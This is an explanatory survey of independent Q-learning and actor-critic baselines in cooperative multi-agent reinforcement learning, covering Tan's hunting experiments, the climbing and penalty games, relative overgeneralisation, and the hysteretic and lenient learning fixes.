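# Independent Q-learning and independent actor-critic as baselines in cooperative multi-agent learning

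## What independent learning is and what it is compared with

Independent learning is the simplest way to train a team of artificial agents. Each agent runs an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning algorithm on its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. The two standard forms of independent learning are independent Q-learning (IQL), in which each agent estimates how much reward each of its actions will bring, and independent actor-critic (IAC), in which each agent adjusts its behaviour directly and uses an estimate of future reward only as a guide.

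Most researchers meet independent Q-learning and independent actor-critic as baselines, which a paper runs for comparison with its own method. The proposed methods usually let agents pool information during training, and in the papers that made those methods famous, the independent baselines usually lost. Later re-tests often found a small gap or none. Judging whether the baselines earned their poor reputation requires knowing what the competing methods have in common and where they differ.

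### A team task with partial views

*Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues, 2017) uses small battles in the video game StarCraft as a testbed, with a separate agent controlling each unit. Each agent receives the distance, relative position, health and weapon cooldown of the units inside its field of view, and nothing about the rest of the map. All the agents receive the same reward, so if one unit blunders, the reward drops for everybody, and the agents can't tell from the reward alone which unit was at fault.

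The usual formal model of such a task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of $n$ agents;
- a set of states $s$, which the agents do not observe directly;
- a set of actions for each agent, where one action from every agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$;
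- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, \mathbf{a})$, which give the chance of each next state;
- a team reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, a single number for the whole team;
- a set of local observations $o_i$ for each agent $i$, with probabilities that depend on the joint action and the new state;
- a horizon (the number of steps) or a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

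An agent never observes the state, so it does better if it remembers what it has seen. For example, when an enemy has just walked out of view, the agent can tell that it is still nearby only from past observations. Agent $i$ therefore acts on its history $h_i$, the sequence of its own actions and observations so far. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after each history, and the team's joint policy is the product of the individual policies. The goal is to find the joint policy with the highest expected sum of discounted team rewards. Policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, as Amato points out, but they do well when that observation reveals nearly everything.

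Finding the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process, with one decision-maker who observes the full state, can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Every method discussed here, centralised or not, is therefore an approximation.

### Q-learning and its independent form

Q-learning is a single-agent algorithm. It keeps a table with one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, an estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent has a reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, and it corrects the entry it has just used:

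$$y = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b), \qquad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y$$

Here $y$ is a fresh estimate of the entry, equal to the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action $b$. The new entry is a weighted average of the old one and $y$, and the learning rate $\alpha$ is the weight on $y$. Suppose the old entry is 4, the reward is 1, the best next entry is 5, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Then $y$ is 5.5, and the entry rises to $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 5.5 = 4.15$. While learning, the agent mostly picks the action with the highest entry but occasionally picks one at random to keep testing the alternatives.

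IQL gives every agent a copy of this algorithm. Agent $i$ keeps only $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, values for its own history and its own action:

$$y_i = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_i(h_i', b), \qquad Q_i(h_i,a_i) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\, Q_i(h_i,a_i) + \alpha\, y_i$$

Here $h_i'$ is the old history with the latest action and observation added. The formula has no term for the other agents, but they affect it through the reward $r$ and the next observation, which both depend on the joint action. Amato explains that agent $i$ learns a value averaged over whatever its teammates were doing when it took action $a_i$. If the teammates had fixed policies, that average would be a good answer to a single-agent problem. In larger tasks, a neural network replaces the table, but the logic of the update stays the same.

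### Actors and critics

Actor-critic methods learn both a policy, called the actor, and a value estimate, called the critic. The actor is usually a neural network with parameters $\psi$ that outputs action probabilities. The critic $V(h)$ estimates the expected reward from history $h$ onwards under the current policy. After each step the algorithm computes the error $\delta = r + \gamma V(h') - V(h)$, which is positive when the outcome was better than the critic's estimate. It then changes the actor's parameters in proportion to $\delta \, \nabla_\psi \log \pi(a \mid h)$, which makes action $a$ more likely if $\delta$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The same error is used to correct the critic. In IAC, agent $i$ has an actor $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ and a critic $V_i(h_i)$, both restricted to its own history. Independent PPO (IPPO) does the same but limits how far each update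 can move the policy.

Only the actor is needed after training, so a designer can give the critic information that the actor will never have. One large family of IAC's competitors is based on this idea.

### Three ways to organise the learning

Under fully centralised control, one controller collects every agent's observations and picks the joint action. The team is then a single agent with a very large set of actions, so ordinary Q-learning applies to the joint values $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, where $\mathbf{h}$ is the collection of all histories. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, used one agent to command all the units in full games of StarCraft. The controller can coordinate perfectly, but it needs fast and reliable communication throughout operation.

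Centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE) pools information only during training, typically in a simulator. The algorithm may then use the full state, the other agents' actions or anything else the simulator provides. During execution, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato remarks that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and he takes it to cover any information or coordination that is available in training but not in execution.

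Independent learners are often compared with two kinds of CTDE method. Actor-critic methods with a centralised critic keep the individual actors and give the critic the full state or all the agents' histories, sometimes with the joint action as well. Value decomposition applies to Q-learning. VDN, the earliest of the well-known deep versions, trains the sum of the agents' individual values to match the team's return. QMIX replaces the sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises. In both, if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action has the highest estimated team value.

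Independent Q-learning (IQL) and value decomposition networks (VDN) differ mainly in how they train agents. Suppose two agents act once and the team earns 10. IQL moves each agent's value towards 10 separately, while VDN moves the sum of the two values towards 10, so the update to each agent's value depends on the other's value. After training with either method, each agent estimates action values from its own history and picks the action with the highest value.

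Independent learning makes the fewest assumptions of these arrangements. Each agent learns only from its own observations and actions and the team reward. This approach needs no simulator or joint training phase, so it also suits agents that must learn after deployment.

The main reason to avoid learning joint values is that there are so many of them. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, consider seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners together store $7 \times 6 = 42$ values per state. A joint-action learner, which observes the other agents' actions and learns a value for each joint action, stores $6^7 = 279{,}936$. An eighth agent would raise these totals to 48 and 1,679,616. A centralised Q-learner with a neural network does not store a table, but it still has to find the best of the 279,936 joint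 actions at every step. Value decomposition is useful because it reduces that search to seven separate choices among six actions.

Partial observation widens the gap further, because a central controller can also react to combinations of the agents' histories. Amato works out a case with four agents, each with four actions and five possible observations, over ten steps. The number of decentralised joint policies has about 23.5 million digits, while the number of centralised policies has about $2 \times 10^{28}$ digits. Most of the extra policies make one agent's action depend on something that only another agent has observed, so a team cannot simply learn a central policy and split it among the agents.

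### Why teammates make the environment shift

Independent learning pays for its small tables with non-stationarity, the change in an agent's learning problem that occurs because the other agents are learning too. The effect is easiest to write down when every agent observes the state. Let $a_{-i}$ stand for the actions of everyone except agent $i$, and $\pi_{-i}$ for their current policies. From agent $i$'s side, the probability that action $a_i$ leads from $s$ to $s'$ is

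$$P_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s) \; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The true transition probabilities $T$ never change, but the transition probabilities that agent $i$ experiences, $P_i$, average $T$ over its teammates' actions, weighted by their policies $\pi_{-i}$. $P_i$ therefore changes as the teammates learn. Agent $i$'s apparent reward is averaged in the same way, so it can change too. Foerster and colleagues identify $\pi_{-i}$ as the non-stationary part of the equation that IQL tries to solve. With partial observation, teammates act on histories that agent $i$ cannot observe, so the average must also run over those histories and the hidden state, but it still depends on $\pi_{-i}$.

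A toy task shows how much a partner's learning can change the value of an agent's actions. Two agents each choose left or right, once per round. The team earns 10 if they match and 0 otherwise. The partner currently goes left 90% of the time, so for our agent left is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and right is worth 1. If the partner then learns to go left only 10% of the time, left is worth 1 and right is worth 9, even though the rules of the game have not changed.

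Our agent's table adjusts slowly. It still holds 9 for left, and with a learning rate of 0.1 that entry falls on average to about 3.8 after ten more tries and about 2.0 after twenty. The entry for right stays near 1 until the agent tries it. Meanwhile, the partner is learning from our agent's behaviour in the same way, and if our agent keeps choosing left, the partner has a reason to drift back to left. So the values each agent is trying to learn change as the other learns. A table of joint actions would avoid this problem, because its entries are 10 for a match and 0 for a miss whatever the partner tends to do.

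The dispute over independent learners is mainly about how much nonstationarity matters in practice. The convergence guarantees for single-agent algorithms assume a stationary environment, and an agent's environment is not stationary while its teammates are learning. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017) observe in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* that single-agent methods suffice when the other agents are not learning, even if those agents act at random with fixed probabilities. The problem comes from changes in the other agents' policies, so it should be less severe when those policies change slowly. Foerster and colleagues accept that independent Q-learning can learn well as long as each agent gradually tracks the others' policies, and they describe it as conventional wisdom that the problem is not severe in practice, at least for learners without deep networks.

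### Parameter sharing and the word "independent"

Any of these methods can be combined with parameter sharing, in which all agents use and update one set of network weights. Each agent still chooses its action from its own history, and the input usually includes a label identifying the agent so that the network can produce different behaviour for different agents. Sharing gives each network more training data, since with seven agents every step of the game yields seven examples for the one network, whereas separate networks would get one each.

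Authors have used "independent" both for agents that share network weights and for agents that don't. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) defines independent actor-critic learners as agents that each have their own actor and critic network. Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, share the weights of both actors and critics across the team and still call IPPO independent. They do not consider MAPPO independent, though it is closely related and also shares weights, because its critic takes the full state as input. *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further, using one network and one store of past experience for all its agents.

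Other authors classify parameter sharing differently. Amato considers a shared network a centralised component, so he counts any method that uses one as a form of CTDE and says that the standard implementations of IPPO are not strictly decentralised. Terry and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call full sharing the most extreme case of centralised learning. Pina, Artaud and colleagues (2024), in *Fully Independent Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reserve "fully independent" for agents with separate networks. *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving the parameter-sharing versions their own names, IAC-PS and IPPO-PS.

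"Independent" can describe either what an agent's values and policy take as input or how its weights are learned, and both usages are defensible. When IPPO with shared weights matches MAPPO with shared weights, the result is evidence that the centralised critic added little, but not that robots with no link between them could have learned the task separately. Even training separate networks doesn't quite show that, because in nearly all experiments with independent learners, every agent runs the same algorithm and updates at the same time on the same episodes. Amato thinks this coordination already brings them close to CTDE. Terry and colleagues trace parameter sharing to a 1993 paper by Ming Tan, which is also the paper the field cites for independent Q-learning.

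## Tan's 1993 comparison of independent and cooperative hunters

Tan (1993), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether agents that cooperate during learning outperform the same number of agents that don't communicate, and what drawbacks cooperation has. Tan used the agents that didn't communicate as the benchmark, so IQL was a baseline from the start. But Tan distinguished "independent" from "cooperative" agents differently from later authors, which changes what the result means for the dispute over centralised training.

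### The hunting task

Tan's hunters chase randomly moving prey on a 10 by 10 grid. At each step, every hunter and prey moves up, down, left or right, and several agents may occupy the same cell. In the basic version, a hunter captures a prey by sharing its cell. The hunter receives a reward for the capture and a penalty for every move without one, so faster captures earn a higher total reward. Only the hunters involved in a capture receive the reward, whereas later benchmarks usually give all agents the same team reward.

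A hunter can locate prey only within a square patch around itself. It perceives the offset to the nearest prey, for example (−2, 2) for a prey in the lower left corner of a patch that reaches two cells each way. If the patch contains no prey, the hunter gets a default signal. A hunter with this range has 26 possible perceptions (25 offsets and the default) and four actions, so its Q-table needs 104 entries. The hunter has no memory and no information about the other hunter.

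Each hunter updates its table with ordinary Q-learning, using its current perception $x$ in place of the state. It chooses actions at random, with probabilities that favour the higher values:

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{e^{Q(x,a)/T}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x,b)/T}}$$

All the values are equal at the start, so every action is equally likely. As the values begin to differ, the hunter favours actions with higher values, and a lower temperature $T$ strengthens this preference.

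Each trial ends at the first capture and is scored by the number of steps taken. Tan recorded the average score during training and again after performance had levelled off, in a test where the hunters always took the highest-valued action. Independent learners took clearly fewer steps than hunters that moved at random.

### Sharing sightings

Tan began with one hunter, one prey and a scout, an extra agent that moves at random and cannot capture anything. At each step the scout sends the hunter its action and what it perceives. The hunter knows where the scout started, so it can track the scout's position and work out where a prey seen by the scout is relative to itself. It uses this information only when it can't see a prey itself. The hunter with a scout needed fewer steps to catch the prey in both training and test, and its advantage grew with the scout's range.

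Next, two hunters scouted for each other. This helped only if they could see far enough:

| Range of sight | Mutual scouts against independent hunters, in training | In test |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Worse | No significant difference |
| Middle | No significant difference | Better |
| Longest | Better | Better |

Tan attributes the failure at the shortest range to the short-sighted scout, which could not stay with a moving prey long enough. The hunter received a sighting, set off, and lost the signal before it could learn to catch up. The extra perceptions enlarged the Q-table without giving the hunter useful experience.

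### Sharing policies and episodes

In the second case study, two hunters pursued one prey that either could capture alone. The hunters no longer shared sightings, and Tan compared several ways of pooling what they had learned.

In one version, both hunters used a single table, so it got two updates per step instead of one. One hunter kept the table, and the other sent in its perceptions and rewards and received actions in return. In another version, each hunter had its own table, and the two averaged their tables every 10, 50 or 200 steps. In a third, a hunter that had just made a capture sent its partner the full sequence of perceptions, actions and rewards from that episode, and the partner replayed it to update its own table.

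All of these hunters learned faster than the independent ones, and all reached the same final performance. Tan found no conclusive evidence that any of the three methods was better than the others. Novices that received episodes from an expert, which always took the shortest path to the prey, learned fastest. The methods did differ in how much communication they needed. Sharing one table requires a short message per step, while averaging requires sending whole tables, which takes a lot of communication when the tables are large or the hunters average often. Exchanging episodes also works between hunters with different ranges of sight, because each hunter interprets the episode for itself.

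Later authors call the use of a single shared table "parameter sharing", and its benefit depends on the task. Berenji and Vengerov, in *Cooperation and Coordination Between Fuzzy Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested it on agents that chase rewards which appear and vanish at random places. When each agent had a separate copy of the world, agents that shared a policy beat independent agents, even those that had trained for several times as many steps. When the agents were in the same world, where a reward disappears once an agent reaches it, those sharing a policy did much worse than independent agents. Berenji and Vengerov attribute this to a loss of diversity. Tan's two hunters also pursued one prey in one world, but either could finish the hunt, so similar behaviour did them little harm.

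### Hunts that need two hunters

In the third case study, a capture required both hunters to be on the prey's cell or next to it. The independent hunters did poorly. With two prey on the grid, each hunter learned to head straight for a prey. They succeeded if they happened to choose the same one; otherwise, both received penalties. Their performance kept fluctuating during training.

Tan attributed the problem to the fact that an independent hunter perceives the same thing whether its partner is beside it or far away, and so added the partner's offset to each hunter's perception. For a hunter with a two-cell range, this raised the number of perceptions from 26 to as many as $26 \times 26 = 676$. These hunters learned slowly at first but soon overtook the independent hunters and settled at far fewer steps per capture. Hunters that also scouted for each other learned even more slowly at first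 but ended with the best performance. The ranking was the same with only one prey, even though two independent hunters could both simply approach it. Tan took this as a sign that the cooperative hunters had learned some kind of herding but did not analyse their movements.

The learning curves come from typical runs, so they show less about variation between runs than the averages in the earlier case studies do. The gap is still large enough to make the ranking credible.

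The partner-observing hunters also had a learning partner, so they faced non-stationarity just as the independent hunters did. Tan changed only what each hunter could perceive, and that change produced most of the improvement.

### Two meanings of "independent"

Tan called hunters cooperative if they exchanged information or observed one another. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier later classified agents by what they learn, distinguishing those that ignore other agents from those that estimate the value of joint actions. All of Tan's hunters, including those that did best in the joint hunt, learned values only for their own four moves, so none estimated the value of a joint action.

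| What the hunters did | Tan's label | Label under the later definition |
|---|---|---|
| Kept separate tables and used their own sight | Independent | Independent |
| Used one table | Cooperative | Independent, with parameter sharing |
| Averaged tables or exchanged episodes | Cooperative | Independent, with some pooling of experience |
| Perceived the partner's position | Cooperative | Independent, with a larger observation |
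| Sent each other sightings | Cooperative | Independent, with communication |

Some would dispute the second row, since Amato counts a shared network as centralised training. Even on that reading, Tan's paper is weak evidence for centralised training. The hunters that pooled their learning, the closest thing in the paper to CTDE, learned faster but ended up no better. The hunters that ended up better had extra information while hunting, which a CTDE method does not supply because each trained agent must act on its own observations. So when a paper cites Tan for the claim that independent learners fail to coordinate, the experiment supports only the narrower claim that agents that cannot perceive their partners do badly when success depends on where the partners are.

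Sen, Sekaran and Hale showed in 1994 that separate learners can coordinate without exchanging information. In their experiment, two agents that knew nothing about each other learned separately to push a block along a set path, and their policies came to complement each other. Coordination was probably easier in this task than in Tan's joint hunt, because each agent's push affected the movement of the block, whereas an independent hunter's perception of a randomly moving prey gave it no information about its partner.

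### A tabular test with a centralised learner

Tan never ran a centralised learner on the hunting task, but Atif, Atif and colleagues (2026) ran one on a similar game in *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate*. Two predators chase two prey on grids of 5 by 5 and 8 by 8, and the prey also learn. Every agent's table covers the positions of all four agents, so none has the limited sight that hampered Tan's independent hunters. An episode ends after two captures or 200 steps. They varied speed (equal, faster predators or faster prey) and stamina (unlimited or limited), and ran each of the six resulting settings with ten random seeds and 200,000 training episodes.

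In IQL, each agent has a table over its own five actions and learns from its own reward. In central Q-learning (CQL), each team has one table over its 25 joint actions and learns from the summed reward. The study pairs IQL and CQL predators with IQL and CQL prey in all four combinations to measure each method separately in each role.

CQL was the worse method for both predators and prey. It did significantly worse in 22 of 24 comparisons on the small grid and in all 24 on the large grid. CQL predators took up to 18.2 more steps to capture prey, and CQL prey were caught up to 24.4 steps sooner. CQL predators were also no better at coordinating. A team counted as coordinated only if it made more captures than its members did with random partners, and surrounded prey or caught them together more often than random predators did. CQL predators did not meet this standard in any setting on either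 grid. IQL predators met it in two settings, both on the small grid, and only barely.

Part of the problem was how CQL agents used their table. Each agent chose its move by averaging the joint values over everything its partner might do. Suppose flanking is worth 10 if the partner also flanks and 0 if it doesn't, while chasing is worth 6 either way. Flanking then averages 5 over the partner's two actions, so both agents chase, even though the table shows that flanking together is worth more. Atif and colleagues therefore tested a variant in which the predators carry out the best joint action in the table. On the small grid, with faster prey and unlimited stamina, this cut capture time from 40.8 steps to 23.7. On the large grid, the variant was 6 to 15% slower than ordinary CQL in every setting.

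The large grid has about 11.3 million possible states (the small one has about 280,000), and the agents reached only about half of them, many just once. Values started at zero and most rewards were negative, so actions an agent had never tried looked better than those it had tried. On the large grid, in 51 to 82% of visits for IQL and 87 to 94% for CQL, the highest-valued action was one the agent had never tried in that state, so choosing the best joint action mostly meant trying something new.

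This also made the comparison sensitive to how the code chooses among actions tied for the highest value. In the usual implementation, IQL takes the first action in the list, which here is a move to the right, and CQL picks at random. With these rules, games between two IQL teams on the large grid ended sooner than games between two CQL teams in five of the six settings. When Atif and colleagues made both methods break ties at random, the CQL games ended sooner in five of the six. At equal speed, for example, the IQL games had been 5.5 steps shorter, and after the change the CQL games were 5.6 steps shorter. On the small grid, where the agents had tried most of what they needed, the tie rule changed capture times by at most two steps.

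When two teams of the same kind play each other, a shorter game may result from better predators or worse prey. In most of the large-grid settings, the CQL games were short because CQL prey were easy to catch. The results by role are therefore more informative than the results from games between like teams.

The agents on the large grid beat random play in every setting, which is the usual sanity check. Atif and colleagues conclude that a tabular comparison also needs to check how much of the state and action space the agents tried and whether the methods break ties in the same way. Ties were probably not a problem for Tan's hunters during training, because the selection formula gives tied actions equal probability. Their tables were also small, and Tan trained until performance had levelled off.

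The 2026 experiments did not tune the learning settings for each method. When the extra rewards that guide agents towards or away from each other were removed, the gap between the two methods at equal speed shrank to at most 1.4 steps in games between like teams. The larger limitation is that one predator can capture a prey alone, as in Tan's first two case studies. A version that requires two predators was built but not run. IQL's advantage therefore comes from a game in which teamwork is optional, whereas Tan's independent hunters lost when it was required. The payoff games that Claus and Boutilier studied, and the pursuit tests that Matignon and colleagues ran later, are closer to this harder case because the reward depends on the agents choosing the right actions together.

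## How independent learners miss the best joint action in payoff-matrix games

In a payoff-matrix game, each agent picks one action, all agents receive the reward listed for that joint action, and the same game starts again. There is no state, and only the other agents' choices are hidden. In 1998 Claus and Boutilier used such games to compare independent learners with joint-action learners, and researchers still use the games they designed.

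With no next state, the Q-learning update shrinks to

$$Q_i(a_i) \leftarrow Q_i(a_i) + \alpha\,\bigl(r - Q_i(a_i)\bigr)$$

Each value is then a running average of the rewards that followed the action, with the most recent ones weighted most heavily.

### Why joint-action learners did little better

Besides its table of joint values $Q(a,b)$, Claus and Boutilier's joint-action learner keeps a count of how often its partner has chosen each action $b$. It turns the counts into probabilities and rates its own actions by their expected value:

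$$EV(a) = \sum_b \Pr(b)\, Q(a,b)$$

In the simplest test, two agents played a matching game like the left-or-right task above. The joint-action learners settled on a match slightly sooner than the independent learners. Claus and Boutilier attributed the small gap to how the agents choose actions. If the partner goes left 70% of the time, the joint-action learner computes a value of 7 for left. The independent learner's running average for left is also about 7, because it has encountered the partner's choices in the same proportions. The joint-action learner has a complete table of the game but loses most of that information when it averages over the partner's actions, as the centralised Q-learners of Atif and colleagues did on their predator grids.

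In the penalty game, agents that judge each action by its average payoff can miss the best joint action. Each agent has three actions. The team earns 10 if both choose the first or both choose the third, 2 if both choose the middle one, and a penalty $k$ if one chooses the first and the other the third. Every other combination pays 0. Against a partner who picks at random, the first and third actions are worth $(10+k)/3$ each and the middle action is worth $2/3$, so the middle action looks best whenever $k$ is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that the harsher the penalty, the less often the agents reached a joint action that pays 10.

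### The climbing game

In the climbing game, agent A chooses a column and agent B a row. The table's margins show each action's average reward against a partner who picks at random.

| | a0 | a1 | a2 | B's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **b0** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| **b1** | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| **b2** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| **A's average** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best joint action is a0 with b0, which has a payoff of 11. Early in learning, both agents choose more or less at random, so their action values approach the averages in the margins. A comes to prefer a2 and B comes to prefer b2, so play starts at a2,b2, which has a payoff of 5.

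B still explores occasionally. While A mostly plays a2, B learns that b1 gives a reward of 6 and switches to it. Once B mostly plays b1, A learns that a1 gives 7, compared with 6 for a2, and switches too. The team's reward has now risen from 5 to 6 to 7, but it rises no further. If A alone tries a0 or B alone tries b0, the reward is -30. The agents can get 11 only by switching at the same time, and neither has any reason to try.

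A joint action from which no single agent can gain by switching alone is a Nash equilibrium. The climbing game has two, a0,b0 and a1,b1. Claus and Boutilier's theorem states that independent learners and joint-action learners both end up at an equilibrium, under four conditions:

- The learning rate shrinks over time, slowly enough that its sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of its squares is finite. A rate of $1/t$ at step $t$ qualifies.
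- Each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often.
- At every step, each action has a non-zero probability of being chosen.
- The probability that an agent picks an action other than its current favourite falls to zero.

Under these conditions, the probability that the agents play an equilibrium approaches 1. Claus and Boutilier supported the theorem with an informal argument that agents need many exploratory moves close together to leave an equilibrium, and that this becomes rarer as exploration fades. The theorem holds whether the agents reach the equilibrium with a payoff of 7 or the one with a payoff of 11.

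Joint-action learners were more likely to reach the best joint action when they were made more optimistic, so that each agent favoured actions with a high best-case reward. An independent learner can't copy this method directly, because it has no table of joint actions in which to look up the best case.

### Relative overgeneralisation

The trap in the climbing game is called relative overgeneralisation, where an agent prefers an action that does fairly well with many partner actions over one that is best only with the right partner action. Wiegand (2003) named it in *An Analysis of Cooperative Coevolutionary Algorithms* while studying a different kind of learner, in which separate populations of candidate solutions evolve together and each candidate is scored by how well it works with members of the other populations. The winners tended to do reasonably well with an average partner, and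 *Cooperative Coevolution and Univariate Estimation of Distribution Algorithms* calls them "jacks-of-all-trades".

Independent learners can miss the best joint action even when there are no penalties. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) gives an example with no negative rewards. Each agent earns 10 if both play a, and 0 if only one does. Each earns 5 if both play b, 6 if one plays b and the other c, and 7 if both play c. Against a partner choosing uniformly at random, a averages 3.33, b averages 3.67 and c averages 4.33, so both agents drift to c and earn 7 instead of 10.

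According to Wei and Luke, this failure needs at least three actions per agent, which they suggest is a reason it drew little attention in multi-agent reinforcement learning, where test problems often had few actions. To see why two actions are too few, suppose the best joint action is for both agents to play a, which earns 10. Both playing b earns $z$, and the two mismatches earn $x$ (the first agent on a, the second on b) and $y$ (the reverse). A random partner misleads the first agent only if $y + z > 10 + x$, and the second only if $x + z > 10 + y$. Adding the two gives $z > 10$, which contradicts the assumption that a,a is best. At least one agent will therefore favour a, and the other can then follow.

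An agent's part of the best joint action becomes its best choice only if its partner plays the matching action often enough, and how often depends on what else the partner plays. In the climbing game, if B divides its play between b0 and b1, it must play b0 more than 77% of the time before a0 becomes A's best choice. If B divides its play between b0 and b2, 31% is enough. The first threshold is higher because a0 and b1 together yield −30.

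Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, use the broader term "action shadowing" for cases where a worse individual action hides a better joint one. They prove that cooperative Q-learners act optimally if each agent learns a best response to the others, no shadowing hides the best joint action, and there is only one best joint action. They add that poor group behaviour is far from universal, because an equilibrium tends to reinforce itself once agents are near it. Whether independent learners fail thus depends heavily on the payoffs.

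### Two repairs: hysteretic and lenient learning

Both repairs are based on the idea that a low reward may be the partner's fault. An agent that discounts low rewards estimates what an action can earn with a cooperative partner, which is what matters once the partner has learned. Distributed Q-learning, the extreme version, never lowers a value. It finds the best joint policy in deterministic games, but when rewards are random it can't tell a lucky reward from a good action.

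Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues introduced in 2007, lowers values slowly. It uses one learning rate for good news and a smaller one for bad news. With $y$ again standing for the fresh estimate, the update is

$$Q_i(s,a_i) \leftarrow \begin{cases} (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \alpha\, y & \text{if } y \ge Q_i(s,a_i) \\ (1-\beta)\,Q_i(s,a_i) + \beta\, y & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

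The climbing game shows what the second rate does. Matignon and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.1 and $\beta$ to 0.01 there. Against a random partner, A's value for a0 settles where the upward and downward pushes cancel:

$$0.1\,(11 - Q) = 0.01\,\bigl[(Q + 30) + (Q - 0)\bigr]$$

The value of a0 is 6.67, and the same calculation gives 3.33 for a1 and 5.42 for a2. For B, it gives 6.67 for b0, 4.76 for b1 and 4.17 for b2. Both agents now rank their part of the best joint action first while their partner is still choosing at random, so they don't start out favoring a worse joint action.

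A drawback of hysteretic learning is its bias towards noisy rewards. In the partially stochastic climbing game, a1,b1 pays 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. Once B is playing b1, a hysteretic agent's value for a1 settles near 12.7, above the 11 that the best joint action pays.

Lenient learning makes the forgiveness temporary. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, an edited version of a 2005 report, give each action its own temperature $T$, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% every time the agent chooses that action. A reward at or above the action's current value always triggers an update. A reward below it triggers an update only with probability

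$$0.01 + 2.5^{-2T}$$

At first the agent ignores 99% of disappointing rewards. After about 1,240 tries of the action, $T$ has fallen to 1 and the agent counts 17% of those rewards. After about 1,700 tries, it counts 84%. By then the partner's behavior has probably settled, so a low reward is more likely to reflect the action itself, and a value inflated by luck falls back to the action's average reward.

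Panait and colleagues ran each game 1,000 times and repeated that ten times. Lenient agents finished on the best joint action in 99.2% of runs of the climbing game, in 99.9% when one reward was noisy, and in 93.5% when every reward was noisy. FMQ, which favours actions that often yield their highest reward, did so in only about 40% of runs of the last version, even after extensive tuning. Wei and Luke later extended lenient learning to games with several states. Their version ranked in the top group more often than any other method they tested, including ordinary independent Q-learning, and usually needed tuning of at most one parameter.

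### Five causes of failure, tested separately

Matignon and colleagues set out to find which features of a game defeat which independent learners. They distinguish five problems:

- **Pareto-selection.** Several joint actions are equally good, and mixing parts of them is bad, as with the two 10s in the penalty game.
- **Non-stationarity.** Each agent's learning problem changes as its teammates learn.
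- **Stochasticity.** The game's own rewards or transitions are random, and an agent can't tell that randomness from a change in a teammate's behaviour.
- **Alter-exploration.** Teammates sometimes act at random in order to explore, and the others learn from the results. If each of $n$ agents explores with probability $\epsilon$, the probability that at least one does so is $1-(1-\epsilon)^n$. At 10% each, that is 19% for two agents and 41% for five.
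- **Shadowed equilibria.** Deviating alone from the good equilibrium costs more than the worst deviation from an inferior joint action. In the climbing game, a lone deviation from a0,b0 can cost the team 41, while nobody who deviates from a2,b2 can bring the reward below 0.

They then compared independent Q-learning, which they call decentralised Q-learning, with several variants that also learn independently. One was recursive FMQ, their improved version of FMQ, which works only in games with a single state. It tracks the average and highest reward of each action. The more often the highest reward occurs, the closer the action's rating is to it. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended on the best joint action or, in Boutilier's game, at the best end state.

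| Game | IQL | Hysteretic | Recursive FMQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty game, $k=-100$ | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing game | 16 | 100 | 100 |
| Climbing game, one noisy reward | not run | 82 | 100 |
| Climbing game, all rewards noisy | not run | 0 | 58 |
| Five-agent penalty game | 100 | 91 | 97 |
| Five-agent penalty game, noisy | 10 | 56 | 94 |
| Boutilier's game, $k=0$ | 100 | 100 | not applicable |
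| Boutilier's game, $k=-100$ | 6 | 100 | not applicable |

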